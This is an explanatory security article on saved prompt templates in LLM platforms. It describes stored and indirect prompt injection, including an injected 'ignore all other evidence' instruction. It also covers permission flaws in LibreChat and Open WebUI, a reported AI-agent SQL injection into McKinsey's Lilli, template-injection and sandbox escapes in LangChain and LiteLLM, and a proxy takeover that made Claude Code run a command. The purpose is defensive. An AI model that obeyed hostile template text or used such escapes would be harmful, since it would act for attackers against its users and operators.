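# Saved prompt templates as a security risk in LLM platforms: injected instructions, stored malicious content and defences

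## What a saved prompt template is and how it can cause harm

A prompt template is reusable text that an application stores and inserts into later conversations with a large language model (LLM). Many templates have named slots for whoever runs them to fill in, such as {document} in "Summarise {document} for a manager". People save templates to avoid retyping requests, and companies save them so that a whole department or a piece of software uses the same wording each time.

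Saved prompt templates carry a security risk because a template's author is often not the user who runs it. A malicious author can insert instructions for the model, code for the software that fills the slots, or a script for the browser that displays the template. The harm occurs when someone opens or runs the template, perhaps weeks later and perhaps without ever having read it.

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, which developers train models to prioritise over what the user types. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the term to September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The paper distinguishes direct prompt injection,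 in which the attacker types to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the victim's application retrieves. A hostile template fits neither definition neatly, because its user is a victim, as in indirect injection, but its text arrives in the place reserved for the user's or developer's own instructions.

### The forms a saved template takes

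The simplest form is a saved prompt that users run with a slash command. *Prompts*, a manual page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations host themselves, describes how this works. An author writes the text, gives it a command such as /summarize and sets who may use it. When a user types the command, the application shows a form with a field for each slot in the text, inserts the answers and sends the result to the model. If the author shares the prompt publicly, every user of that installation sees it in the menu that appears when they type a slash.

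ChatGPT applies custom instructions to every chat, without the user entering a command. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, described the feature at its launch in July 2023 as a way to customise the system prompt. A custom assistant packages such instructions for other people. OpenAI's version, the custom GPT, combines them with reference files, tools such as web search, and connections to outside services. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs and directs their creators to plugins. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, plugins can also bundle reusable instructions with connected apps, so people will still run instructions that somebody else wrote.

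Developers who build their own LLM applications often keep prompts in a registry, outside the application's code. LangSmith, LangChain's platform, saves each change as a commit, with details including the author, the date and a hash (a fingerprint that identifies one exact version). LangChain also runs a public prompt hub, where people and programs can fetch templates that others have published. A program can pull a prompt from the hub by giving its author's handle, and the stored prompt can include a choice of model. OpenAI plans to shut down its own equivalent, reusable prompt objects, on 30 November 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. It tells developers to move the text into their application code, where ordinary code review can cover it.

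Templates can also come from someone else's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data, and an MCP server can offer prompts that typically appear to the user as slash commands. The specification calls these prompts "user-controlled", and the revision of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026) clarifies that this refers to who decides when to use a prompt. The server defines the content, so the text behind a familiar command can change from one use to the next.

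Coding agents, which edit files and run commands as a model directs, take their standing instructions from files. According to Anthropic, its agent Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and teams share the project's copy through version control. Agents can also use skills, which Agent Skills' *Specification* defines as folders containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts that the agent can run. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, and Anthropic places them in the system prompt. The agent loads the full instructions when it activates the skill, and the remaining files only when needed. An experimental field lists tools that are approved in advance to run. One skill can therefore combine instructions, scripts and a request for permissions.

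These forms differ most in what triggers the insertion. The user invokes a slash command each time, custom instructions and CLAUDE.md files load automatically, and the agent can choose to load a skill.

### One harmless template in six steps

An office worker might write "Summarise {document} for a manager", save it under a slash command and share it with colleagues. The template passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and each interprets it by different rules.

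While a user is typing an instruction into a template, it is only text, and the only decision at this stage is whether that user is allowed to save templates. In Open WebUI 0.3.8, for example, only administrators could write or change a shared prompt, and every signed-in user could run it.

When a user saves a template, the application stores its text in a database record. Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7045* (2026), a reply to a vulnerability report that its publisher has since withdrawn, lists the record's fields in the version at issue: the command, the identifier of the user who created it, a title, the content and a timestamp. The interpreter at this stage is the database engine. If the application pastes the template's text into a database command instead of passing it separately, the engine can run part of the text as a command. This is SQL injection, which Brodt and colleagues trace to a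 lack of separation between SQL code and data. Instruction files and skills are usually stored on disk instead of in a database, so write access to the folder or repository is the concern there.

When a colleague types the command, the application fetches the template by requesting the matching record from the store. The database engine interprets this request too; for a prompt hub or an MCP server, a computer outside the organisation answers it. The main danger at this step is that the wrong text comes back. LangChain explains that a program pulling a prompt from LangSmith can name an exact commit hash. Without one, an edit in the registry can change what the program sends to the model even though nobody has changed the program.

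A template engine renders a template by filling its slots to produce the final text. LangSmith supports two formats, f-strings and Mustache. LangChain recommends f-strings, a Python notation, for simple prompts and Mustache, which has loops and conditionals, for prompts that need more structure. A template with loops and conditionals is a small program that the engine executes. Some engines, such as Jinja2, evaluate even more complex expressions. If a server runs such an engine without restrictions, a malicious template can make the server read data or run code. This attack is called server-side template injection.

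A saved template can cause harm when a browser **displays** it in the library, the editor or a preview. Browsers treat certain characters as markup, so a platform has to neutralise them before putting an author's text on a page. If it doesn't, an author can save script that runs in the browser of anyone who later views the template, which is called stored cross-site scripting (stored XSS). This can happen before the template is rendered and without the viewer running anything. For example, Open WebUI's editor lets people preview old versions beside their authors' commit messages, and the browser has to handle all of that text safely.

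The platform combines the template's text with the system prompt and the conversation so far, marks each part with role delimiters (markers that tell the model whether text comes from the system, the user or the assistant), and passes the whole to the model. According to NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, most LLMs have no mechanism that separates the user's instructions from those of the system prompt. Delimiters and training make a model more likely to rank the instructions correctly, but don't guarantee it. A template's author can also set the role labels. Model Context Protocol allows a prompt's messages to carry either the user's role or the assistant's, so a server can supply text that the model receives as its own earlier answer.

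A defence built for one of these interpreters does little to protect the others. Neutralising markup protects the browser, but the model can still read a hostile English sentence, which contains nothing that a database or template engine would execute. Brodt and colleagues class the outcome of SQL and script injection as deterministic and that of prompt injection as non-deterministic, so a hostile template can appear harmless in a test and cause harm on the next run.

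### Controlling the template and controlling a value

In the example, "Summarise {document} for a manager" is the template string, which consists of the fixed words, the slot and any logic. The document that fills the slot is a value. An attacker who controls the template string has far more options than one who controls only a value.

Whoever writes a template string decides what text comes before and after each slot and, on some platforms, which role the text carries. They also write in the template engine's own notation, so they can try to exploit any weakness in the engine. A malicious author can misuse ordinary slots too. Open WebUI fills some slots without asking the user to type anything, including the user's name, email address and biography and, if the user has granted access, their location and clipboard. A template with the email slot puts each user's address into that user's prompt.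 The address goes to the model, not the author, so a thief would still need a way to get it out, such as a tool the model can use to send data.

In a correctly built application, someone who controls only a value can attack only the model. The application gives the engine the template string and the value separately, and the engine copies the value in as plain text without evaluating any template notation inside it. This protection is lost if a programmer joins the two before rendering, or renders the result a second time. Even when it holds, it does not protect the model. After rendering, the manager's summary request and the document form one continuous text, and the model may follow an instruction on page nine of the document instead of the manager's request. LLMs cannot reliably separate instructions from data as databases can separate a query from its parameters, and Brodt and colleagues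 cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre for the warning that prompt injection is not SQL injection.

### Four ways an attack can begin

A template's author can attack other users by publishing or sharing a template that looks useful but contains something harmful. The platform itself works as its makers intended. How far the attack spreads depends on the sharing model. If only administrators can write shared prompts, the attacker needs an administrator's account. Public hubs, however, are designed to distribute strangers' templates, and at least one has already distributed hostile ones.

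*A user saves hostile text without knowing it.* Someone copies "the best custom instructions" from a forum, or installs a skill after reading only its description. Permission checks do not help, because the user is allowed to save the text. An agent may also save hostile text itself. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker cannot access the agent's files or memory and introduces text only through normal channels, such as a message or an outside resource, and that the agent then saves the instruction.

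An outsider with a stolen password, access to a breached database or write access to a shared repository can change a template that people already trust. Users who checked it once have no reason to check again. The version history shows the edit if the attacker made it through the application, but an edit written directly to the database may not appear there.

*Malicious text is inserted into a harmless template.* The template's author and user are both honest, but the text that fills the slot contains an attack. NVIDIA gives the example of an application that answers questions about people's favourite books using entries that readers submit. Instead of a title, one reader submits an instruction to ignore all other evidence and name a particular book. When the application's search puts that entry into a prompt about someone else, the model names the attacker's book.

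All four cases involve a second party. A person who writes a hostile template that nobody else can run usually gains nothing, because they could have typed the same words into the chat. NVIDIA similarly observes that when someone jailbreaks a model, using prompts to bypass its restrictions, the person affected is in most cases the one who attempted it.

A private template can harm people other than its author when it has effects beyond the author's own conversation. If the platform renders templates on its server with a vulnerable engine, a private template runs with the server's permissions and may be able to access other customers' data. If the model drives an agent that can read a shared mailbox or change a customer database, a private template can make the agent do things that the template's author has no permission to do directly. A template may also stop being private because an administrator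 opens it to investigate a complaint or its owner shares it with a team.

### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues, who also measured how often planted instructions take effect in a later session, model the attack on stored cross-site scripting (XSS). In both, an attacker places content in an application's lasting storage, where it does nothing until the application uses it again. The attacker does not need to be online when that happens, or to know who the victim will be or what the victim will ask.

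They call the LLM version cross-session stored prompt injection, in which text that enters in one session changes the model's behaviour in a later one. They divide it into four stages: hostile text enters the system (injection), survives the end of the session (persistence), returns to the model's input in a later session (incorporation) and changes what the model does (activation). An attack can fail at any stage. Their framework leaves out attackers who write directly to the store, although text planted through such a breach also takes effect later.

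Saved templates make incorporation easy. Agents often summarise or rephrase what they put into memory, which may weaken a planted instruction, but platforms normally keep templates word for word. Xie and colleagues also distinguish text that a system loads by default from text it loads only under some condition, such as a successful search. Custom instructions and CLAUDE.md files load by default, so an instruction planted there reaches the model automatically, while one behind a slash command reaches it only when somebody picks the command.

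The delay between storing malicious text and its taking effect makes an attack harder to detect and trace. The text may look harmless when it is stored, so a filter that watches for immediate misbehaviour does not flag it. When the text later takes effect, the activity log shows an honest user making an ordinary request. To find the cause, an investigator has to identify which stored text went into the prompt, which version it was, and who last changed it.

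The analogy is weaker when it comes to the remedy. A web page can mark an author's text as text, so that a browser displays any script in it without running it. No equivalent marking guarantees that an LLM will treat text only as text. A platform also cannot simply strip the instructions out of a template, because a template is meant to instruct the model.

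## Who can read, change and delete stored templates

A platform cannot strip the instructions out of a template, so it has to control who writes them. It stores records such as the owner and the sharing rules alongside the template's text, and its code checks those records when a request arrives. In most of the documented failures, the rules were sound, but one route through the server's code did not apply them.

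### What a platform keeps beside the text

In Open WebUI 0.3.8, a template's record had no sharing settings. The developers added an access field in a later version, a copy of which is hosted on Hugging Face. Every ordinary user could access a template if this field had no value, but only the owner could if it held an empty set of rules. A programming mistake that lost the field's value would therefore have exposed a private template to every ordinary user.

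The current version of Open WebUI also keeps a history of each template. It creates a new template version whenever someone changes the text, name, command or access settings, and it marks one version as live. People who manage the template can make an old version live again and delete any version except the live one. Each version is a separate database record containing its own identifier, the template's identifier and a snapshot of the template.

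In Open WebUI, a user who belongs to several groups gets every permission that any of those groups has. Administrators can grant permissions but not deny them, so to keep one person from using something that a group can use, they have to remove that person from the group or stop sharing it with the group.

Platforms also differ on whether someone who can read a template can change it. According to Anthropic's *Sharing prompts in the Claude Console*, any member of a workspace who has the link to a shared prompt can edit it, and the console saves each edit as a revision with its author's name. Solace's product is stricter. According to its *Sharing Prompts*, viewers can insert a prompt into a chat, editors can also save new versions, and only the owner can delete the prompt or decide who shares it. Anthropic's arrangement lets a careless or hostile colleague change the text that everyone else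 runs, but the team can use the revision history to notice and undo the change.

### Changing fields that the editing page does not show

LibreChat is an open-source chat application modelled on ChatGPT. When a user edits a saved prompt, the browser sends the server a JSON message, which consists of named fields and their values. The editing page offers only the fields that users are meant to change, but anyone with an account can write this message by hand and add other fields.

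MITRE's *LibreChat's Improper Input Validation in Prompt Creation API Enables Unauthorized Permission Changes* (2025) is the official record of the resulting flaw, listed as CVE-2025-66451 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In version 0.8.0 and earlier, the server did not filter sensitive fields out of the message before passing it to the function that updates the database. Version 0.8.1 fixed this.

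Wiz's *CVE-2025-66451*, which the security company labels as AI-generated, lists exposed fields including the author's identifier and displayed name, the creation date and productionId, whose name suggests that it selects the version in use. If an attacker replaced the author's identifier, the real author got an error when trying to edit the prompt. Wiz adds that the attacker might be able to become the owner, and Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in LibreChat* (2026) also describes the flaw as a way to gain unauthorised access. According to Wiz, the attack works only on prompts that the attacker can already access, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The likely victim is therefore someone who shares a prompt with a colleague and loses control of it.

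Security researchers call this mistake mass assignment. OSV's *CVE-2025-7104* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an earlier case in LibreChat's agents, where the same unfiltered update let a user overwrite the author and the access level. LibreChat fixed the agents in version 0.7.9, but prompts stayed exposed until 0.8.1.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-10363* (2025) reports that a flaw in LibreChat 0.7.5 let users create, use and share prompts even if an administrator had not given them permission.

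### Acting on a record that belongs to someone else

A request to delete a template usually includes the template's identifier. The server must check that the template exists and that the user may delete it. Before version 0.7.6, LibreChat omitted the second check, so any user with an account could delete other people's prompts by supplying the prompts' identifiers. OSV's *CVE-2024-11167* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. That score is for an attack that requires no account, but the entry's description refers to authenticated users. The change history in ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2024-11167* shows a reduction to 5.3 in July 2025, which fits the description better.

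Open WebUI made a subtler mistake with its version history. A request there carries two identifiers, one for a template and one for a history entry. The server checked the user's right to the template, then fetched the history entry by its own identifier without asking whether the two belonged together. In simplified form, the correct sequence is:

```
prompt = find_prompt(prompt_id)
require(may_access(user, prompt))

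entry = find_history_entry(history_id)
require(entry.prompt_id == prompt.id)   # the missing comparison

use(entry)   # compare, restore or delete
```

An attacker could specify one of their own templates, pass the first check, and supply the identifier of an entry from someone else's history. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2701* (2026) lists three operations with this gap. Comparing two versions returned the full text of both. Restoring an old version copied the victim's text into the attacker's template, where the attacker could read it. The third operation deletes a version. A fourth operation, which displays a single entry, already checked that the entry belonged to the specified template.

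*CVE-2026-54015* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists 0.9.6 as the version that fixed the flaw. To exploit it, an attacker first had to obtain the victim's history identifiers, which are long and hard to guess. The attacker could not change or delete the victim's live template, but deleting a history entry can remove evidence of an earlier change or the clean version an administrator would want to restore.

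A different Open WebUI flaw did let users change live instructions. In Open WebUI, a "model" can be an assistant built on an underlying LLM, with its own system prompt and access settings. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-44562* reports that a user with permission to import models could overwrite any existing one whose identifier they knew, including its system prompt, access settings and choice of underlying LLM. Everyone who used that assistant afterwards would have received answers shaped by the attacker's instructions. Corgea, a security company, found that the code for ordinary updates checked ownership and filtered the access settings, but the import code did neither. An administrator has to grant the import permission, so an attacker would probably have been someone the organisation trusted with a narrower task.

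### Reading a template that others are allowed to run

People often want colleagues to use an assistant without seeing its instructions. Before version 0.9.5, Open WebUI had no setting that allowed this for its models. An owner who wanted a group to use a model gave the group "read" access, which also let members retrieve the model's system prompt. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45387* (2026) dates the public report of this vulnerability to 15 May 2026.

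OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2728* (2026) explains why owners would not have expected this. The chat application's model list left out the system prompt, and the list of editable models did not show the model at all. But anyone who knew the model's identifier could open its editing page or request its details directly, although the server refused to save changes. The people who reported the flaw suggested a separate "use" permission, which they believed would suit 99% of the cases in which owners grant read access.

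In an earlier complaint about the same product, published in March 2025 as CVE-2024-7045, Protect AI's bug-bounty service huntr reported that any signed-in user of Open WebUI 0.3.8 could list and read every saved prompt because the server did not check whether the user was an administrator. Open WebUI replied in July 2026 that the feature was working as designed, because users had to read the shared commands to choose one and the software had no private prompts that could leak. After Open WebUI took the dispute to the CVE Program, huntr agreed to withdraw the record, and its official status has been "rejected" since 13 August 2026. On that date, huntr's report page still listed the finding as valid and awaiting a fix.

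Open WebUI's reply is convincing for that version, because the project had not promised to restrict who could read commands. But it does not address the case of an administrator who pasted a password or a client's name into a shared command. Even with the software working as designed, every signed-in user could read that text.

### The McKinsey Lilli case

In the LibreChat and Open WebUI flaws, attackers worked through the application and exploited a missing check. An attacker who can send commands to the database bypasses the application's checks entirely. The best-known report of such access to stored prompts concerns Lilli, an internal AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its more than 43,000 employees.

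CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes an attack that the start-up's own AI agent carried out on 28 February 2026. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where a server accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to a database. Its programmers had protected the values in each request against SQL injection but inserted the JSON field names directly into the database command, so an attacker could put SQL into a field name. The database's error messages repeated those names, and the agent used them across fifteen attempts to work out the structure of the command, until the database returned live data.

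CodeWall claims that within two hours its agent had full read and write access to a production database with 46.5 million chat messages. It says that the database also held Lilli's system prompts and that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request. CodeWall describes its testing as limited to verification and does not claim to have changed any prompt.

McKinsey confirmed much less. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), the firm acknowledged a vulnerability and said it had fixed it within hours. It also reported that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else unauthorised had accessed client data. McKinsey did not address write access or the prompts. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended CodeWall's post before publication.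 That gives the post some support, but the claim is Price's own and he did not specify which statements McKinsey had checked.

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), judged the vulnerability credible but its claimed extent unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, and its figures could count database rows rather than records the agent retrieved. Kiledjian also doubted the two-hour timeline, since extracting data by this method is usually slow. He rejected CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs, because that depends on whether the organisation audits its database and keeps versions of its configuration.

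The figure of 95 writable system prompts combines two separate statements by CodeWall. CodeWall lists 95 configurations, containing system prompts and model settings, among findings that it places "beyond the database". It says separately that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts in the database, but does not say how many. Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, combined the two statements in a comment that The Stack quoted, and Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) repeated the combined figure as reported. The 95 configurations may be the same prompts that the agent could write to, but CodeWall does not say so.

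None of these accounts reports an altered prompt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* attributes the claim of read and write access to CodeWall and lists only the vulnerability and its repair as confirmed by McKinsey.

### Which measures would have stopped which failure

**Editable fields.** An allowlist names the fields that a user may change, such as the title and the text, and the server refuses changes to any others. It would have stopped both of LibreChat's mass-assignment flaws. It is also safer than a list of forbidden fields, because users can't change a new field until a programmer adds it to the list. A similar list would have blocked the injection that CodeWall reported. Databases accept values separately from a command but generally do not accept field names that way, so programmers have to check each name against a fixed list. An allowlist would not have stopped LibreChat's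 deletion flaw, where the attacker needed only an identifier, or protected system prompts from the Open WebUI import flaw, because legitimate editors also need to change that field.

Ownership checks would have stopped the deletion, history and import flaws. For the history flaw, OSV recommends including the template's identifier in the database query, so that a request for someone else's history entry finds nothing and the programmer does not have to remember a comparison afterwards. Forgotten checks are the recurrent problem here. Open WebUI had the right check on one history operation but not on three others, and it guarded ordinary model updates but not imports. Shared code helps prevent such gaps. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-69221*, LibreChat fixed a leak of sharing settings with a single check that covers agents, groups of prompts and MCP servers. Ownership checks would not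 have stopped CodeWall's reported injection, which sent commands directly to the database, or stopped a colleague with permission to edit a LibreChat prompt from replacing its author.

**Separate rights to use, read, edit and publish** a template would have prevented the exposure of system prompts in Open WebUI. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-45387*, the fix tightened access control on the system prompt field for users with read access to the model. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Prompts* gives an example from security operations, where junior analysts use an assistant through its chat window but cannot access its prompt library.

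Hiding a template's text from its users does not fully protect it, because the model still receives the text and a user may get the model to repeat it. Users who cannot read a template also cannot check it for hostile instructions, so somebody else has to. That is one reason for a separate right to publish, under which an editor's change reaches other users only after a second person approves it. This would limit what a dishonest editor, or someone who stole an editor's password, could do. It would not stop an attacker who can overwrite the record that selects the live version, as LibreChat's productionId field may have allowed.

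The Lilli case is the clearest argument for separate database credentials. An endpoint that saves search queries does not need to change system prompts. If it had connected to the database with an account that could write only to the query table, the reported injection could not have altered the prompts. If the account also lacked permission to read the prompts, the injection could not have revealed them either. Separate credentials would not have helped with the permission flaws in LibreChat and Open WebUI, because there the application's own prompt-editing code carried out the attacker's request, and that code needs write access to the prompts.

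An append-only history, which lets the application add entries but not remove them, would have blocked the deletions in Open WebUI's history flaw and made a prompt deleted through LibreChat recoverable. Open WebUI's ordinary interface lets people delete old versions, so its history is more useful to authors than to investigators. To catch edits made directly in the database, administrators need an audit log in the database itself. A history helps only after the damage, when an administrator needs to find and reverse a change.

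*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) proposes an append-only log in which each line carries a hash of its own content. The hash reveals a careless edit, but an attacker who can rewrite the file can recalculate the hash, or delete a whole line without invalidating the others. To expose a missing line, each hash must also cover the previous line's hash, and someone must keep a copy of the latest hash where the attacker cannot reach it.

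Hashes and signatures can also prevent an altered template from running. The same system records a hash for each published prompt or agent definition, recalculates it during installation and stops the installation if the two hashes differ. This works only while the attacker cannot replace the recorded hash. In Lilli, an attacker who could change a prompt could also have changed a hash stored beside it. The paper reports a similar weakness in the system's file of installed resources. By default, the system protects that file with a stamp made using a key on the same machine. A hostile program running as the same user can read the key and forge a valid stamp.

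A digital signature avoids this problem if the private key is kept elsewhere. The signer uses the private key to produce the signature, and the server needs only a public key to check it. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) defines a signature over a piece of prompt text together with its metadata:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(SK,\; H(C \parallel M))$$

Here $C$ is the text, $M$ is the metadata, such as the text's type and source, $H$ is the SHA-256 hash function and $SK$ is the private key. The signature covers both $C$ and $M$, so an attacker cannot keep the approved text and change its source label. If the server checks the signature every time it loads a template, a direct database edit fails the check. A platform would also need to sign the template's identifier and version number and compare them with the expected values. Otherwise an attacker could restore an old version with a genuine signature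 and a known weakness.

A signature does not show that the text is safe. A platform that automatically signs whatever its editing function saves would have signed the prompt that an attacker wrote through Open WebUI's import flaw, and would also sign a template carrying a browser script, as in Open WebUI's CVE-2025-64495. Someone who publishes a prompt with an organisation's stolen keys may also be able to have it signed. *BadEngram* (2026), which tested a signed list of hashes on model files, likewise states that the check misses files that were malicious when signed, a compromised signing system, and changes made after verification.

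Organisations may also leave templates unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing model weights or software packages while treating templates and configuration files as freely editable. Its attack worked through the unsigned templates. Signing the entire release and verifying it whenever the model runs would have prevented the attack.

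Keeping passwords, access keys and client details out of templates would not have stopped any of these attacks, but it would have reduced the harm whenever someone read a template. It would have helped with the Open WebUI history and system prompt flaws, with any secret in the shared commands of version 0.3.8, and with whatever prompts CodeWall's agent saw. It does not protect against an attacker who changes or deletes a template. Removing a password from the live version also leaves it in the template's history, so the safe response is to replace the password itself.

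## How a template can run code on the server or in the browser

A platform has to process text from template authors whom it doesn't fully trust, however well it checks permissions. If the template engine or the browser treats part of that text as code, the author can do things that no permission allows, such as reading the server's passwords or acting through an administrator's account.

### What an author can write in each notation

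f-string, Mustache and Jinja2 templates can all turn "Summarise {document} for a manager" into finished text, although Mustache and Jinja2 put double braces around the slot. They differ in what else an author can write.

| Notation | Read an object's attributes | Branch | Call functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-string | Yes in Python's formatting notation, but LangChain now refuses it | No | No |
| Mustache | Depends on the implementation | Yes, on whether a value is present | In some implementations, only functions that the application supplies |
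| Jinja2 | Yes | Yes, on almost any test | Yes, within the limits of any sandbox |

Chat applications often represent a message as an object with attributes, which are named pieces of data attached to it. One attribute holds the message's text, and others hold details such as an identifier. A template author therefore has a legitimate reason to write a slot such as {question.content}, which inserts only the text.

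LangChain calls the first notation "f-string", which is slightly misleading. A real f-string, which a programmer writes in source code, can contain any Python expression. LangChain's templates use Python's more limited formatting notation, which can read attributes and look up entries in a list or dictionary but cannot call anything.

### Reading the server's data through a LangChain slot

Python adds its own attributes to objects, alongside those the programmer defines. An object links to its class, and the class links to its methods. A method written in Python has an attribute that holds the global variables of the file that defines it, including any modules the file has imported. If one of those is Python's operating system module, one more step leads to the server's environment variables, where many applications keep passwords and API keys. Each step only reads an attribute or a dictionary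 entry, so a template can follow the whole path without calling a function.

GitHub's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* (2025) describes a flaw in LangChain, CVE-2025-65106, that let a template access an object's internals. LangChain read f-string templates with a Python function that returns everything between the braces, and it did not check that the result was a simple name. A slot could therefore contain a path through an object's internals, which Python followed when it filled the slot.

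The damage depended on what the application passed to the template. LangChain has a feature that inserts earlier messages into a prompt as message objects, and an attacker could reach the environment variables through these objects. Most applications pass plain strings, which limits the impact because a string's methods are built into Python and have no link to a file's global variables.

F-string templates were harder to exploit because, in the advisory's example, the application also had to supply a value whose name was the attacker's entire path. Few programmers would do that deliberately, but an application that lists a template's slots and asks the user to fill each one might do it automatically. The attacker also needs to see the result. The engine puts whatever it reads into the prompt, so an attacker who runs the template can ask the model to repeat it.

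The flaw affected applications that accept template strings from people or systems they do not control, including platforms where users save their own templates. GitHub's advisory includes databases among the untrusted sources. Applications with fixed templates were safe, even if strangers could fill the slots.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) rates the severity at 8.2 out of 10 and lists 0.3.80 and 1.0.7 as the fixed versions of langchain-core, the affected package. LangChain handled each engine differently:

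- In f-string templates, a slot may now contain only a simple name. LangChain rejects anything else when a program creates the template, so the author gets an error before anyone runs it.
- Mustache templates can still look inside dictionaries, lists and tuples, but not other Python objects. A slot that tries to do so produces empty text.
- For Jinja2, LangChain blocked all access to attributes and methods, and stopped with an error if a template attempted it.

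LangChain reversed the Jinja2 change within three weeks, in version 1.1.3, because it broke existing templates. LangChain went back to Jinja2's standard sandbox, which blocks internal attributes whose names begin and end with two underscores but permits other attributes and methods. It reasoned that Jinja2 is only for templates from trusted sources. A platform that relied on the stricter rules for protection against its users' Jinja2 templates lost that protection when it updated LangChain.

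### Running code in LiteLLM's proxy

In LangChain, the attacker could only read data. If a template engine can call functions, an attacker can also run commands, as with a 2026 flaw in LiteLLM. LiteLLM is an open-source proxy between an organisation's applications and its LLM providers. It holds the organisation's keys for those providers, so individual applications do not need them.

LiteLLM has an endpoint for testing prompt templates. According to GitHub's *LiteLLM* (2026), the endpoint rendered whatever template it received without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run any code inside the LiteLLM proxy. That code could read provider keys and database passwords from the environment and, depending on the installation, run commands on the host machine. The attacker did not have to save the template or persuade anyone else to use it.

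Two vulnerability records differ on who could do this. Exploiting CVE-2026-42203, the flaw in GitHub's advisory, requires a valid key for the proxy. NVD's *CVE-2026-42203 Detail* lists versions from 1.80.5 up to but not including 1.83.7 as affected, and shows a severity score of 8.6. Averlon's *CVE-2026-37004* names the same endpoint and cause, an unsandboxed Jinja2 engine, but says an attacker needs no login, and scores the flaw 9.8. It lists every version up to 1.82.4 as vulnerable.

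The first account is more credible because it comes from the LiteLLM project and specifies which check the endpoint made. The second may describe a proxy whose operator had not set up keys, but it does not include that detail. Even if a key was necessary, many people could have carried out the attack, because an organisation gives proxy keys to anyone whose software needs to call a model, and the endpoint accepted any of them.

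Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* shows what an intruder gains by running code on the proxy. The company used other flaws to take over the proxy, then inserted a command into a model's reply on its way to Claude Code. Claude Code ran the command on the computer of a developer who had typed only "hello". An intruder in this position can also read every prompt and answer that passes through the proxy.

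Obsidian Security discovered CVE-2026-47101, one of the flaws it used, and describes it as a permissions mistake. A LiteLLM key can carry a list of the endpoints it may use. The list was meant to narrow a key's access, but one part of the code treated it as a grant of access. Ordinary users could write the list themselves, so they could create a key that opened administrators' endpoints. The flaw has been confused with an escape from the template sandbox, which may be due to BerriAI's *Litellm Management Endpoints Jinja2 Sandbox Escape & LFR Fix*. This notice from LiteLLM's developer, which circulates in a copy processed by an LLM, cites CVE-2026-47101 but gives no details of a sandbox escape. The CVE record is not evidence that anyone has escaped the sandbox that LiteLLM added to fix its prompt-testing endpoint.

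LiteLLM had a similar template flaw, CVE-2024-2952, two years earlier. OSV's *LiteLLM has Server-Side Template Injection vulnerability in /completions endpoint* (2026) describes how a hostile template could arrive in a configuration file that accompanies a model. LiteLLM passed the template to Jinja2 without adequate protection, which let the template run code on the server. Developers who secure the page where users type templates can easily overlook templates in other files.

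### Limiting what the engine can reach

The simplest protection is to let untrusted authors use only named slots, because an engine that cannot read attributes or call functions leaves an attacker very little to exploit. For templates from untrusted users, GitHub's advisory recommends f-strings or Mustache with LangChain's new restrictions. It also notes that many chat applications don't need a template engine, because a program can assemble the messages directly. Named slots alone don't support loops, which an author may need to list however many documents a user attaches. In that case, the author can use Mustache, or the application can join the documents into one string first.

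Converting every value to plain text before rendering removes the objects through which LangChain's templates could reach the server's data, but it does not make an unsandboxed Jinja2 engine safe. A Jinja2 template can call functions, which in Python is enough to get from an ordinary string to much of the rest of the running program. Jinja2 also gives templates a few objects of its own, regardless of which values the application passes.

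A platform that wants to offer Jinja2 therefore needs a sandbox, which checks each attribute and call as the template runs. LiteLLM adopted one in version 1.83.7, and it blocks the attributes the reported attack used. LangChain's developers still advise against relying on a sandbox for untrusted Jinja2 templates, because the language can do so much that they consider it hard to contain fully. An application can also weaken a sound sandbox by passing the template an object that has a dangerous method with an ordinary name.

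Another part of LiteLLM shows how such defences fail. The proxy lets administrators write safety filters in Python and test them in a sandbox, which LiteLLM's developers originally built themselves. That sandbox searched the code for forbidden patterns. The security firm X41 D-Sec escaped it with a program that altered its own compiled instructions while running, so the patterns never appeared in the text being searched. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* notes that the proxy runs as root, the account with full control, in LiteLLM's default Docker image. The developers replaced their sandbox with RestrictedPython, an established tool. The escape involved Python code, not Jinja2 templates, and by default required an administrator's credentials. It is still a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone to keep templates from reaching an organisation's keys.

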